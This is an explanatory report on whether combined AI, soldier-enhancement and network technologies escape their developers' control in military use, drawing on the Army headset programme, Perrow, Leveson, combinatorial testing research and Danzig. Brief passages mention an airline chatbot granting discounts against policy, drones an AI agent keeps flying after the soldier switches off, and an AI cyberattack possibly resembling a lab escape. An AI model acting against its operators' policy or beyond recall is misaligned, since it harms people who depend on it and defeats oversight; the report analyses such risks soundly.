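# Combining AI, Human Enhancement and Cyber Technologies Beyond Their Developers' Control, and Why It Matters for Military Use

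## What is being combined, and what losing control means

Technological convergence means combining separately developed technologies into systems in which each changes what the others can do. Armed forces are now trying to combine artificial intelligence (AI), devices that enhance soldiers, and the networks that connect soldiers to each other and to their weapons. A common claim is that even the makers of such combinations cannot predict or control them, and that this matters more when the use is military. The headset that the US Army wants for its infantry is a useful first example because it brings together most of these elements.

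The Army's programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is still at the prototype stage. Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, reports that the Army chose Anduril and Rivet for the programme in 2025, and that Rivet has since delivered its first 70 prototypes of militarised smart glasses. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that Anduril has built several hundred units of its own version, that tests of an upgraded model are due to begin in early 2027, and that the Army may choose between suppliers in 2028.

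Soldier Systems Daily's *Anduril's EagleEye Puts Mission Command and AI Directly into the Warfighter's Helmet* reproduces the company's description of a related product, EagleEye. Sensors spread across the battlefield feed a network called Lattice, which merges their data into one picture. A display in the helmet lays that picture over what the soldier sees, so the wearer can follow a threat on the far side of a wall. The soldier can also use the equipment to send out drones or "call for fires", that is, request an artillery or air strike. These are the manufacturer's claims, not trial results. Terrill reports that Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, envisions adding another link, with the soldier commanding an AI agent that in turn commands the robots and drones. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. There is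 a human in the loop if the soldier must approve each action before the machine takes it, but not if the soldier only sets the task.

EagleEye's listed features don't include monitoring the wearer's body, but when Microsoft won the contract for an earlier headset, the Army expected the device to measure soldiers' health and watch for injuries such as concussion, according to ITPro's *Microsoft wins $480M contract to provide US Army with HoloLens headsets*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Physiological Status Monitoring* describes a chest strap whose sensors produce a strain index, a number that indicates whether the wearer is at risk of heat illness. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, has written about Army research on AI that would use brain and heart signals, read by sensors outside the body, to detect when a soldier is confused or has disengaged from a shared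 task, and would then adapt. Such equipment is a simple brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it.

In the complete combination, a commercial AI model would advise the soldier through the display, monitor the soldier's state and connect to a military network. So far this appears to exist only as pieces in separate projects, but once combined, the pieces would affect one another. Suppose the AI interprets a racing heart as a sign of overload and shows fewer alerts. The soldier then relaxes or moves forward, which changes the heart rate, and the AI adjusts the display again. An intruder on the network could also falsify the display or the heart-rate data. Carrying a separate radio, heart monitor and tablet would give the soldier the same three functions without these feedback loops.

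AI here means software that does things for which people otherwise need judgement, such as recognising a vehicle or proposing a route, and that has mostly learned to do so from data. Human enhancement covers drugs, devices or implants that raise a healthy person's physical or mental performance, or add a new ability. Microsoft's *U.S. Army to use HoloLens technology in high-tech headsets for soldiers* said the earlier model would let soldiers see through smoke and around corners. A headset that did this would count as human enhancement under this broad definition, and so would ordinary night-vision goggles. A cyber capability consists of software and skills for entering, disrupting or defending computer systems. The headset may contain none itself, but anything that depends on a network needs somebody who can defend that network.

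Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Microsoft derived the Army's earlier headset from HoloLens, a commercial product. Anduril then took over the contract, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, joined it in 2025 (Bort, 2025, *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military*). Anduril says the billions of dollars its commercial partners had already invested in augmented reality, computing and sensing help cut cost and speed up development. Many of the parts were therefore designed for customers other than the Army.

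### From a promise to a worry

The idea that such fields would merge is more than twenty years old. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report commissioned by the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, brought together contributors from nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). They saw convergence mainly as promising, and wrote about better health and overcoming disability. One passage described how intelligent machines might, within half a century, create enough wealth to feed, house, educate and care for the whole world, and a recommendation described the success of this research priority as "essential to the future of humanity". The planned applications already included military enhancement.

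The assessment later changed. In a 2013 article, Robert McCreight treated converging technologies as a source of strategic threats, and security institutes took up the theme. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains officials and diplomats, devoted a session to it at the 2024 international summit on responsible AI in the military domain. *Impacts of AI Technological Convergence on International Security*, GCSP's summary of the session, states that as technologies converge, they become hybrid systems whose impact is "increasingly difficult to understand and predict", which is close to the claim at issue here.

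That sentence comes from the organisers' background text explaining why they held the session, not from the panel's findings. The panellists, including a biologist, a computer scientist and a neural engineer, discussed AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology. They warned that attackers could hack devices that read or stimulate the brain, and that AI together with new biological tools lowers the expertise needed to engineer a pathogen. The summary of their remarks includes no test or incident in which a combined system did something that its parts gave no reason to expect. Their point about pathogens arguably suggests the opposite, because they foresaw, at least in outline, an effect of combining two technologies.

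The organisers also wrote that understanding of this complexity "remains superficial" and called for more research. Their sentence could therefore mean that converging systems are unpredictable by nature, so that no reasonable amount of study would let a developer predict what they will do. It could also mean that nobody has studied them much yet. More testing would help in the second case but might not help much in the first.

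### What there is to lose, and who loses it

"Control", like "convergence", is hard to define. In military usage it often means authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition from the military literature that describes the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. To an engineer, control means making a system's output behave in a desired way by adjusting its input. A commander could keep full authority over a platoon with headsets and still not know what the headsets will show.

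Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway and then reach them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the win, because nobody can win the lottery reliably. The definition also separates whoever sets the goal (the "entity") from the means of reaching it (the "system"). The Army is an entity, and the headset is part of its system. An AI agent that pursues goals persistently enough may count as both.

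To be in control, on this account, an entity needs four things:

- It must be able to set goals and to change them later. A platoon leader who calls off an attack needs the agent to drop the old task.
- It needs a working control loop, in which the system senses its surroundings, decides and intervenes, over and over. A display that lags by some seconds breaks the loop at the sensing stage.
- It needs "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. One soldier with a dozen drones and a stream of alerts may run short of it.
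- The goals of the parts must agree sufficiently with the goals of the whole. An agent tuned for speed may serve a cautious commander badly.

This report added the headset examples, but they fit the paper's argument that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. A soldier overwhelmed by alerts has lost control even though nobody else has taken it. According to the paper, a statement about control is also incomplete unless it specifies who has control and at what level. For example, a squad whose displays fail has lost control of its small part of a battle, but the brigade may still reach its objective.

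The definition's drawback is its breadth. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what counts as "reliably", so a commander who tolerates one false marker in ten is in control where a stricter colleague is not. Their examples include courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. For a claim about technologies that escape their developers' control, it is more useful to define loss of control narrowly, as the inability to predict, steer, stop or recall a technology.

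**Prediction** means knowing, within useful limits, what the technology will do. A developer that tested its model on clear daylight images may be unable to predict what advice the model will give a soldier when its inputs are thermal images taken through smoke and the soldier's pulse.

**Steering** means changing what the technology does while it is in use. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. The chatbot worked, but the airline did not manage to make it follow the policy.

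**Stopping** means ending the activity. A soldier can switch off a headset, but drones that an AI agent has already sent out may continue the task.

**Recall** means getting the technology back after its release. The GCSP panel gave the most extreme example, a pathogen that keeps evolving after release. Copied software poses a milder version of the problem.

Any one of these can fail while the others still work. For example, a soldier who cannot predict an agent's next action may still be able to switch it off reliably. A company may know exactly how its model behaves but have no way to withdraw the copy running on a military server.

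Who has lost control, and of what, matters just as much. The developer builds a technology and the deployer, here often a military, uses it. The state is a third party even when the deployer is its own army, because it also makes the law, signs treaties and decides on war. Microsoft's headset shows how a developer can lose influence over a technology. When Microsoft won the contract, the Army said soldiers would not actively use the device to fight opponents, according to ITPro. The contract has since passed to Anduril, whose EagleEye lets the wearer request a strike. EagleEye is a different product, so this does not prove that the original headset moved away from its purpose. Microsoft also gave up its influence through a business transfer, not because the technology did anything unintended. Still, the developer of the first version no longer decides how the work develops.

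The soldier whose drones fly on is an example of a deployer losing control. A state's loss of control can be less visible. Chin and colleagues point to governments that rely on AI recommendations when deciding whether to resort to force. The system may then reshape the strategic goals it was supposed to serve. States may also lack the means to act together, and the GCSP panel observed that AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology have no dedicated arms control forum.

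### Three claims in one

With these distinctions the common claim comes apart into three, each of which could be true without the others:

1. Combinations of AI, human enhancement and cyber technologies are harder to predict than their parts.
2. The developers of these technologies lose control of them.
3. The loss matters more when the use is military.

The first claim is a comparison, so evidence for it has to cover the parts as well as the whole. Interaction failures would support it, because they arise from how parts work together even though each works as designed. A headset that gives bad advice because its AI model gives bad advice on any screen would not. Theory can explain why interaction failures should occur, but it gives no failure rates. The best-known attempt is Charles Perrow's "normal accident", which is to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are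 so tightly coupled that one event triggers the next too fast for anyone to step in. Expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and comparing specialists' judgements, shows what informed people expect, not what happens. Experiments give more direct evidence, especially those on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other information speaks against it, because they can compare people with and without the machine. Military trials can also give such evidence if the testers try the components separately. The results could also go against the claim, since a sensible soldier may catch a model's errors and make the pair more predictable than the model alone.

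Case reports on weapons, cyber tools or AI agents bear most directly on the second claim, but they overrepresent accidents because uneventful years usually go unreported. Contracts and technical arrangements may be more informative, because they determine whether a company can still update, restrict or switch off what it has sold. Chin and colleagues cite the objection that nobody can lose control they never had. It has some force here, since the maker of a rifle cannot control how it is used after the sale either. The evidence therefore needs to show that developers of converging technologies lose some control that makers of ordinary equipment keep, or that the developers themselves believed they had kept.

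"Matters more" in the third claim could mean that a given failure does greater harm in military use, that such failures happen more often there, or that they are harder to correct. Accident records can help show whether the harm is greater if they are compared with civilian ones. Secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to establish how often military failures happen. The evidence on remedies includes laws, audits and weapons reviews, in which a state checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that are party to it to carry out these reviews. A written rule is evidence of what a state has undertaken to do, but only an audit or a documented case can establish whether the rule was followed.

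## Why a combination is harder to predict than its parts

One reason to expect surprises from a combination is that the number of pairs grows faster than the number of technologies. A group of n technologies contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten technologies make 45. A developer who adds an eleventh has ten new pairs to test as well as the new part itself. The 46 technologies in one UK review make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three.

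Many of these pairs will be harmless, so estimating the risk requires an assumption about how often a pair fails. Suppose a system has ten linked parts, and each of its 45 pairs independently has a 1% chance of having a hidden interaction failure. The chance that all 45 pairs are sound is 0.99^45, or about 64%, which leaves about a 36% chance of at least one hidden failure. Under the same assumption, a system with three linked parts has only three pairs and a risk of about 3%, so roughly tripling the number of parts multiplies the risk by about twelve.

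The 1% and the independence are both assumptions for illustration. If all ten parts relied on the same clock, for example, the pairs might all fail together or not at all, and the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 1%. If no two failures ever coincided, the chance would be 45%. It also depends on how the parts are connected. If nine of them communicate only through the tenth, a central hub, there are nine links instead of 45, and the chance falls to about 9%, provided the hub doesn't pass problems from one part to another.

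### Complex interactions and tight coupling

A hidden failure may stay small, but in some systems it can grow. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents to identify those systems. The theory rests on two conditions, complex interactions and tight coupling.

Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot observe directly. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) describes hidden feedback loops that people can only infer from the behaviour of the whole system. Coupling is tight when there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", a phrase Maas quotes from Perrow.

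Either condition alone is often manageable. Perrow counted universities as complex, but a problem in one department can usually wait until someone sorts it out. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled, yet anyone can foresee how it will fall. When both conditions hold, operators don't understand what is happening and have no time to find out. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe how a small local problem at Three Mile Island quickly became a crisis while the staff misunderstood how their actions and the plant's defects were connected. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are common.

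Perrow argued that adding a backup, the obvious remedy, can make matters worse because it is one more part with interactions of its own and may encourage people to take risks. Leveson and colleagues agree and cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had a second rubber seal as a backup. When the first seal failed, it led the second to fail too. The second seal had also helped persuade managers that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather.

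A military headset that adapts to its wearer could meet both of Perrow's conditions. If the heart-rate sensor influences how many alerts appear, a loose chest strap might reduce the alerts and lead the soldier to think the battlefield is quiet. This is a complex interaction because nothing on the display shows that the strap is the cause. If an AI agent also sends out drones using the same data, the system is tightly coupled. A headset that kept all alerts available and waited for the soldier's approval before launching anything would have more slack.

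Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her co-authors point out that an accident can happen without any part failing, whereas Perrow's accidents begin with a failed part. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. When the probe unfolded its landing legs during the descent, the legs produced spurious signals, as expected. The software treated the signals as a landing, in line with what its programmers had been told, and shut down the engines, so the probe crashed. The legs, software and engines had all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the legs would affect the software.

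Engineers test a part against a specification of what it must do under assumed conditions, but joining it to something else can change those conditions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what past disasters can teach AI developers, uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing pointed regulators to the success of a subsystem in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety is likewise a property of the whole system containing an AI model, so the model's good score on a standard test cannot establish it.

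### Applying the theory to AI

Maas, a legal scholar, argued in 2018 that AI systems meet Perrow's conditions. Many AI systems are opaque, and testers cannot simulate every situation the systems will meet. When something goes wrong, operators may be unable to tell whether the cause is a faulty sensor, biased training data, a virus or a deliberately misleading input. Because the systems are opaque, operators also miss warnings. Pilots can learn from a near-collision because they recognise it as one, but it may be unclear what a near-accident inside an AI model would look like. Maas also argued that AI systems are tightly coupled, because on fast networks they act more quickly than the nuclear reactors that inspired the theory, so a human supervisor may notice an error too late to stop it.

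Maas allowed for exceptions. A model that advises on prison sentences may be biased, but courts act slowly enough for somebody to check its advice. In healthcare or transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and may share lessons even with rivals. He thought neither safeguard would hold in competitive settings such as battlefields. These exceptions fit poorly with his statement that regulators should treat normal accidents with AI as inevitable, because they imply that the risk depends on where and how people use a model. He also cites an estimate of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, but it is for the software industry as a whole, not AI in particular.

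More recent papers describe the mechanism in systems with several AI agents. According to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, so an early mistake can turn into a chain of faulty reasoning that a human operator struggles to detect. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) considers AI that controls the water supply to data centres that also run AI, where a single failure could spread well beyond the system where it began. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) develops scenarios for electricity grids and social welfare.

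Scenarios of this kind can show that a path to failure is conceivable, but not how likely it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI system has to describe the interactions in that system, not just call it complex and tightly coupled.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Perrow wrote about systems that were already running. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty that begins when a technology is new. At that stage people can change it easily but don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

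Combinations can make the dilemma worse because their parts differ in age. When Microsoft adapted HoloLens for the US Army, the combination was new and its effects were uncertain, but HoloLens itself already had a settled design and other customers. A company that discovers a problem in such a combination may have to choose between redesigning a part for all its customers and leaving the deployer to deal with the problem.

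The dilemma fits some technologies better than others. A supplier can correct a headset's software within days if the contract and the network allow it, but changing a brain implant may take surgery. Collingridge was also concerned mainly with effects on society, whereas many technical faults are found in testing, long before anybody depends on the product. He advised people to prefer technologies that they can still correct after making a mistake.

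### Preventing such accidents

Some organisations run dangerous operations for years with hardly an accident. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied several of them, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes an early description, which said that these organisations were complex and worked under time pressure, yet the best were "nearly error free". The researchers credited habits such as constantly watching for small irregularities and deferring to whoever knows most about a problem. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. If such habits are enough, accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are not inevitable.

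In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested this optimism against the history of US nuclear weapons. No weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school. But Sagan found a long series of false alarms and near-misses, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. Leveson and colleagues reply that the near-misses support either side, since accidents may have been avoided through luck or because the defences worked.

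The high-reliability research has a more serious weakness as a guide to newly combined technologies, which are unfamiliar to their users and still changing. Leveson and colleagues note that the organizations it studied understood their technology almost completely and rarely changed it. Aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. The researchers also observed them in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather.

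Stability may not be essential to reliability, however. Kroll and colleagues point to large internet platforms, which change constantly and still run reliably. The platforms' engineers agree with management in advance on how much failure to accept, and delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. This method works because brief outages are tolerable, so it is a doubtful model for systems that help aim weapons.

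Leveson rejects the choice between Perrow and the high-reliability school. In her view, accidents of this kind come from faulty control structures, in which the people and software that should keep a system within safe limits receive the wrong information or cannot act on it. She argues that industry should treat safety as a control problem, not a failure problem, according to the trade magazine Control. On this account, the danger in the Mars lander was that the engines could stop too high above the ground. Software that ignored signals from the legs while they unfolded would have removed that danger without any backup.

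She and her co-authors also dispute Perrow's evidence. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled technologies, but airliners rarely crash. He placed manufacturing at the other end, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. His categories fit poorly partly because he classified whole industries, while engineers choose how tightly to couple each design. Air traffic control, for example, is more like the hub with nine links than the system with 45. It divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a controller's mistake.

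This argument weakens Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable more than it weakens the claim that combinations are harder to predict. Leveson and colleagues call his basic point about complexity "obvious and correct", and expect accidents caused by interactions between sound parts to become more likely as those interactions multiply. They also admit that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not achieve the system's purpose.

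Designing accidents out also requires someone to design the whole system. *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, by Judge, Elahi and colleagues, describes "accidental" systems that grow through additions nobody planned together. In August 2019 a lightning strike in England set off a power cut that affected more than a million users and disrupted railways, hospitals and water supplies. Over the preceding decade, many small generators had joined a grid whose procedures and software assumed a few large ones. During the power cut, the small generators together may have lost more output than the two big power stations that shut down. A headset assembled from one company's display, another's AI model and an army's existing network could become an accidental system in the same way, unless someone has the authority to change all three.

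### Whether anyone could have known

Kroll and colleagues challenge the idea of unpredictability more directly. They argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger, but their organisations failed to act. They therefore consider it a misconception that these were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. Engineers repeatedly warned that a cold launch would endanger Challenger, but pressure at NASA and its contractor led them to launch anyway. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank exposed the danger of rising interest rates, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

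Judge and colleagues found the same pattern in other cases. They call such information "unknown knowns", meaning that somebody has it but the people who decide don't have it or don't use it. The researchers acknowledge that hindsight can distort case studies and argue that drawing on many cases reduces the problem. But adding more disasters doesn't fully solve it, because assessing how predictable a disaster was also requires counting similar warnings that weren't followed by a disaster.

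The objection still matters because it changes who is unable to predict a failure. Kroll and colleagues accept that sound parts can fail together through interactions nobody foresaw, but deny that this excuses organisations whose own staff saw the danger. When a company supplies an AI model to an army, the knowledge needed to predict a failure may be divided from the start. The company knows where the model tends to err, and the army knows the noise, smoke and exhaustion in which soldiers will use it. Together they might predict a failure that neither could predict alone, if they were willing and allowed to share what they know.

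### How many conditions a failure needs

The large numbers of pairs and triples would be less worrying if failures rarely required many conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), examined how many conditions had to coincide before software failed. A microwave oven that breaks down only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes needs two. Their own data and the earlier studies they reviewed covered very different software:

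- In 15 years of US recalls of medical devices, 109 reports contained enough detail. Testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions.
- In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of the documented failures needed one or two conditions. None needed more than six.
- A large NASA data system contributed 329 error reports from development and testing, which followed a similar pattern.
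- In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, testing all pairs of input values found over 80% of some kinds of bug, but only about half of those in the software's engine and interfaces.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, has continued this research. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved six or fewer interacting variables.

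A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10^20 combinations, far too many to test. Covering every combination of values for any four inputs is much easier. There are 48,450,000 such combinations, but each test covers 4,845 of them, so the theoretical minimum is 10,000 tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice, and a computer can generate them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that even such thorough testing doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

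These results weaken the argument from counting, but a failure that needs few conditions can still surprise everyone. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a number conversion failed in its software. The failure required only a higher horizontal velocity than the earlier Ariane 4 had reached. A test at the new velocity would have exposed the fault, if somebody had thought to run one. The medical data are also incomplete, because 233 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices lacked the necessary detail. Failures that are hard to reproduce may well be over-represented among those 233. The Deep Space 1 result was weaker for interfaces, which are where a combination joins its parts.

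The finding probably does not carry over to learning systems. To keep the number of tests manageable, a tester sorts the values of each input into a few classes and assumes that the software treats all members of a class alike. That is reasonable for a timer, but much less so for a thermal image. Maas notes that attackers can mislead a neural network with changes to its input that people cannot see. NIST explains that a network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of data, not on written decisions that a tester can trace, and calls testing such systems an unsolved problem. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, argue in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* that the group's method can still add confidence in autonomous systems. A tester could check, for instance, whether the trial images include night, rain and smoke together as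 well as separately.

In **open environments**, the order of events and the surroundings also matter. Ten events that each happen once can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, studied "Mandelbugs", faults that depend partly on indirect factors such as timing or other programs running at the same time. These tended to need more conditions to trigger them than other bugs did. Testers could expect to find them only if the indirect factors were present during the test, and a firing range may lack the jamming, dust or fear that would matter in combat.

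The software studies provide no evidence about human bodies. The medical recalls involved faults in the devices' software, not patients' reactions to the devices. A person has no fixed list of settings and learns or tires between trials, so no test can be repeated exactly. Researchers also could not put a soldier through 20,000 trials. The few-condition rule may therefore be a fair guide to the conventional software that connects a headset to a radio, but it is unknown whether the rule also holds for the AI model's advice or the soldier's response to that advice.

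### From possible failures to actual ones

None of these theories, including Perrow's and Leveson's, gives engineers a failure rate to use in the formula. In the example with ten parts, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed 1% chance of a hidden failure per pair. If that chance were 0.1%, the risk of at least one hidden failure would be about 4%, and if it were 5%, the risk would be about 90%.

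In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, Perrow conceded that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. That would make his theory circular. He suggested testing it on systems outside his list, with stricter definitions.

*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) reports that some established industries have reduced accidents and deaths over long periods, which suggests that complexity does not always make systems less safe. It also warns that complexity is now outgrowing engineers' methods. The warning is based on theory, case studies and consultation with specialists, not on a measured rise in failures caused by interactions between parts. To measure how often such failures occur in military combinations, an armed force would have to record every combination it uses, including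 those that never cause trouble, and establish after each failure whether the parts had worked as designed.

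## Why losing control may matter more in military use

*Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig's report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that armed forces will lose control of some of the technologies they create, and that striving for superior weapons makes this more likely. Danzig, who was US Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, treats the US national security establishment as both developer and deployer. That fits nuclear weapons better than commercial AI models, which companies build and armies then adopt.

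Danzig starts from the premise that complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. An emergent effect is behaviour of the whole system that none of its parts shows alone. He draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which is based partly on an interview with him, gives two nuclear examples. The United States accidentally dropped two bombs on North Carolina, neither of which detonated, and it underestimated the yield of a test at Bikini Atoll, so fallout reached more than 600 people. These cases show that serious errors happen even with closely guarded weapons, but not how often. Sabotage is also easier to hide in a system that its own operators cannot follow.

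Danzig's next premise is that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". The threat of retaliation can dissuade an enemy who is deciding whether to attack, but a software error involves no such decision. The premise is nearly true by definition, although a state that fears retaliation has a reason to prevent accidents that its opponent could mistake for an attack.

Danzig then argues that rivals soon copy a new technology, and that their safety standards are likely to be less ambitious and less well funded. Some evidence supports him. Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that China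 copies American AI models at a fraction of the cost and removes their safeguards. He put the American lead at six to 12 months. Michael was defending his department's priorities, so his testimony is weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

However, copying does not have to lead to careless use. *Safety Not Guaranteed* formally models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Danzig's premise about rivals is therefore more plausible for some pairs of states than for others.

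Danzig concludes from these premises that progress towards superiority should increase the risk of losing control. This conclusion depends on what rivals would do if the United States held back, which he leaves open. If they would develop the same technology anyway, American restraint would prevent few accidents. Danzig also says that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. His argument therefore cannot establish how much the risk would increase, or whether the added accidents would outweigh the attacks that superiority deters.

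He wanted the United States to plan for accidents, design systems that fail less destructively, and help its opponents keep control of theirs, but he did not ask it to give up its lead. He had little faith in keeping a human in the loop. Breaking Defense reproduces a checklist that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used before starting new programmes. The checklist covers how long a major competitor would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if somebody stole it. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points to a precedent for helping opponents with safety, since states shared safety technologies during the Cold War.

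### Danzig on AI and cyber since 2018

More recently, Danzig has urged the US military to move faster. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, Danzig (2025) warns officials that they urgently need to prepare for AI's effects on cybersecurity. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he explained that AI automates both the defence of software and attacks on it. Whoever uses it first can repair their own systems before anybody attacks them, and can plant ways of attacking an opponent's software as a deterrent. The advantage is large but brief, because competitors follow quickly.

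This is partly compatible with his earlier warning. Repairing software early removes weaknesses that could cause an accident or help a saboteur, and he still expects rivals to catch up. Planting hidden code in an opponent's network is harder to reconcile with the warning. The code interacts with a system that the code's developer can only partly observe, and if it misfires, the opponent may think an attack has begun.

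Danzig raised a similar problem in the interview. He said that if an AI system carried out a cyberattack, he would not know whether it was a malfunction, something like an escape from a laboratory, or a deliberate act. In 2018 he had argued that deterrence does not prevent accidents. His remark in the interview suggests that accidents may also undermine deterrence, because a government that cannot tell an accident from an attack does not know whether to retaliate.

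### How military use differs

Danzig's argument explains why armed forces may lose control, but it does not show that this loss would be worse than a civilian one. The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) refers to "unique ways" in which turning new technologies into weapons can endanger peace. Most of the proposed differences between military and civilian loss of control, however, are differences of degree.

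The clearest reason is that military systems face an opponent who looks for failures. Suppose a model misreads one picture of a vehicle in 10,000 because of an unusual pattern of light and shade. On a civilian road this would rarely matter, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck and make the rare failure routine. Danzig told Breaking Defense that companies can try out self-driving cars on real roads, whereas a military test cannot reproduce what an enemy will do, because the enemy aims to surprise. Banks and hospitals have attackers too, but many of those want money and gain little from destroying their victim.

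Secrecy makes it harder to learn from failures. Cummings (2026) explains in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* that companies running autonomous vehicles on public roads in the United States must report crashes to the federal road safety agency. Competitors and researchers can then learn from crashes that did not involve them. An army that published similar reports about its weapons would reveal their weaknesses to opponents. It can still circulate reports internally, but then the company that supplied a faulty model and allies using the same model may not learn of the fault.

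Secrecy is not complete, though, as the V-22 Osprey shows. The aircraft, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Scharre reports that a US Government Accountability Office investigation found that the programme, under time pressure, had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

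The Osprey also illustrates the pressure to field a technology early. Its programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. Similar pressure now comes from Pete Hegseth, secretary of the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself. According to the department, he told an audience at SpaceX that "speed wins" and that obstacles to AI, including those in testing and evaluation, now count as operational risks. A new team has the authority to waive requirements not set by statute. This creates a clear incentive to skip tests, although the speech does not show whether the team has waived any.

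Armed forces also rush new weapons because they oversell them internally. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes this to rivalry between the services, a "can-do" culture and programme managers who exaggerate to win money. In one of its examples, the US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on a gun that fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, then cancelled it in 2021. Such projects waste money, but armed forces can't lose control of a weapon that never works well enough to field. The greater danger is a technology that works well enough for commanders to want it but fails in conditions that nobody tested.

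**Lethal and irreversible effects** are the most obvious difference from civilian use. An airline can honour or refund a discount that its chatbot offered by mistake, but nobody can undo an air strike. Breaking Defense gives the hypothetical example of an AI model that mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. A civilian model could make the same mistake when sorting photographs without killing anyone. The harm depends on what the model's output is used for, so this difference applies to targeting far more than to military payroll or spare parts.

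Distance, jamming and the need for silence can prevent a commander from recalling a military machine. The operator of a civilian chatbot usually runs it on its own servers or on others it can reach. But a drone may be beyond radio range, or an enemy may be jamming its signal, and a submarine may keep silent to avoid discovery. Designers then have to decide in advance what the machine should do when it loses contact. If it stops, the enemy can defeat it simply by jamming, but if it carries on, its commander can no longer call it back.

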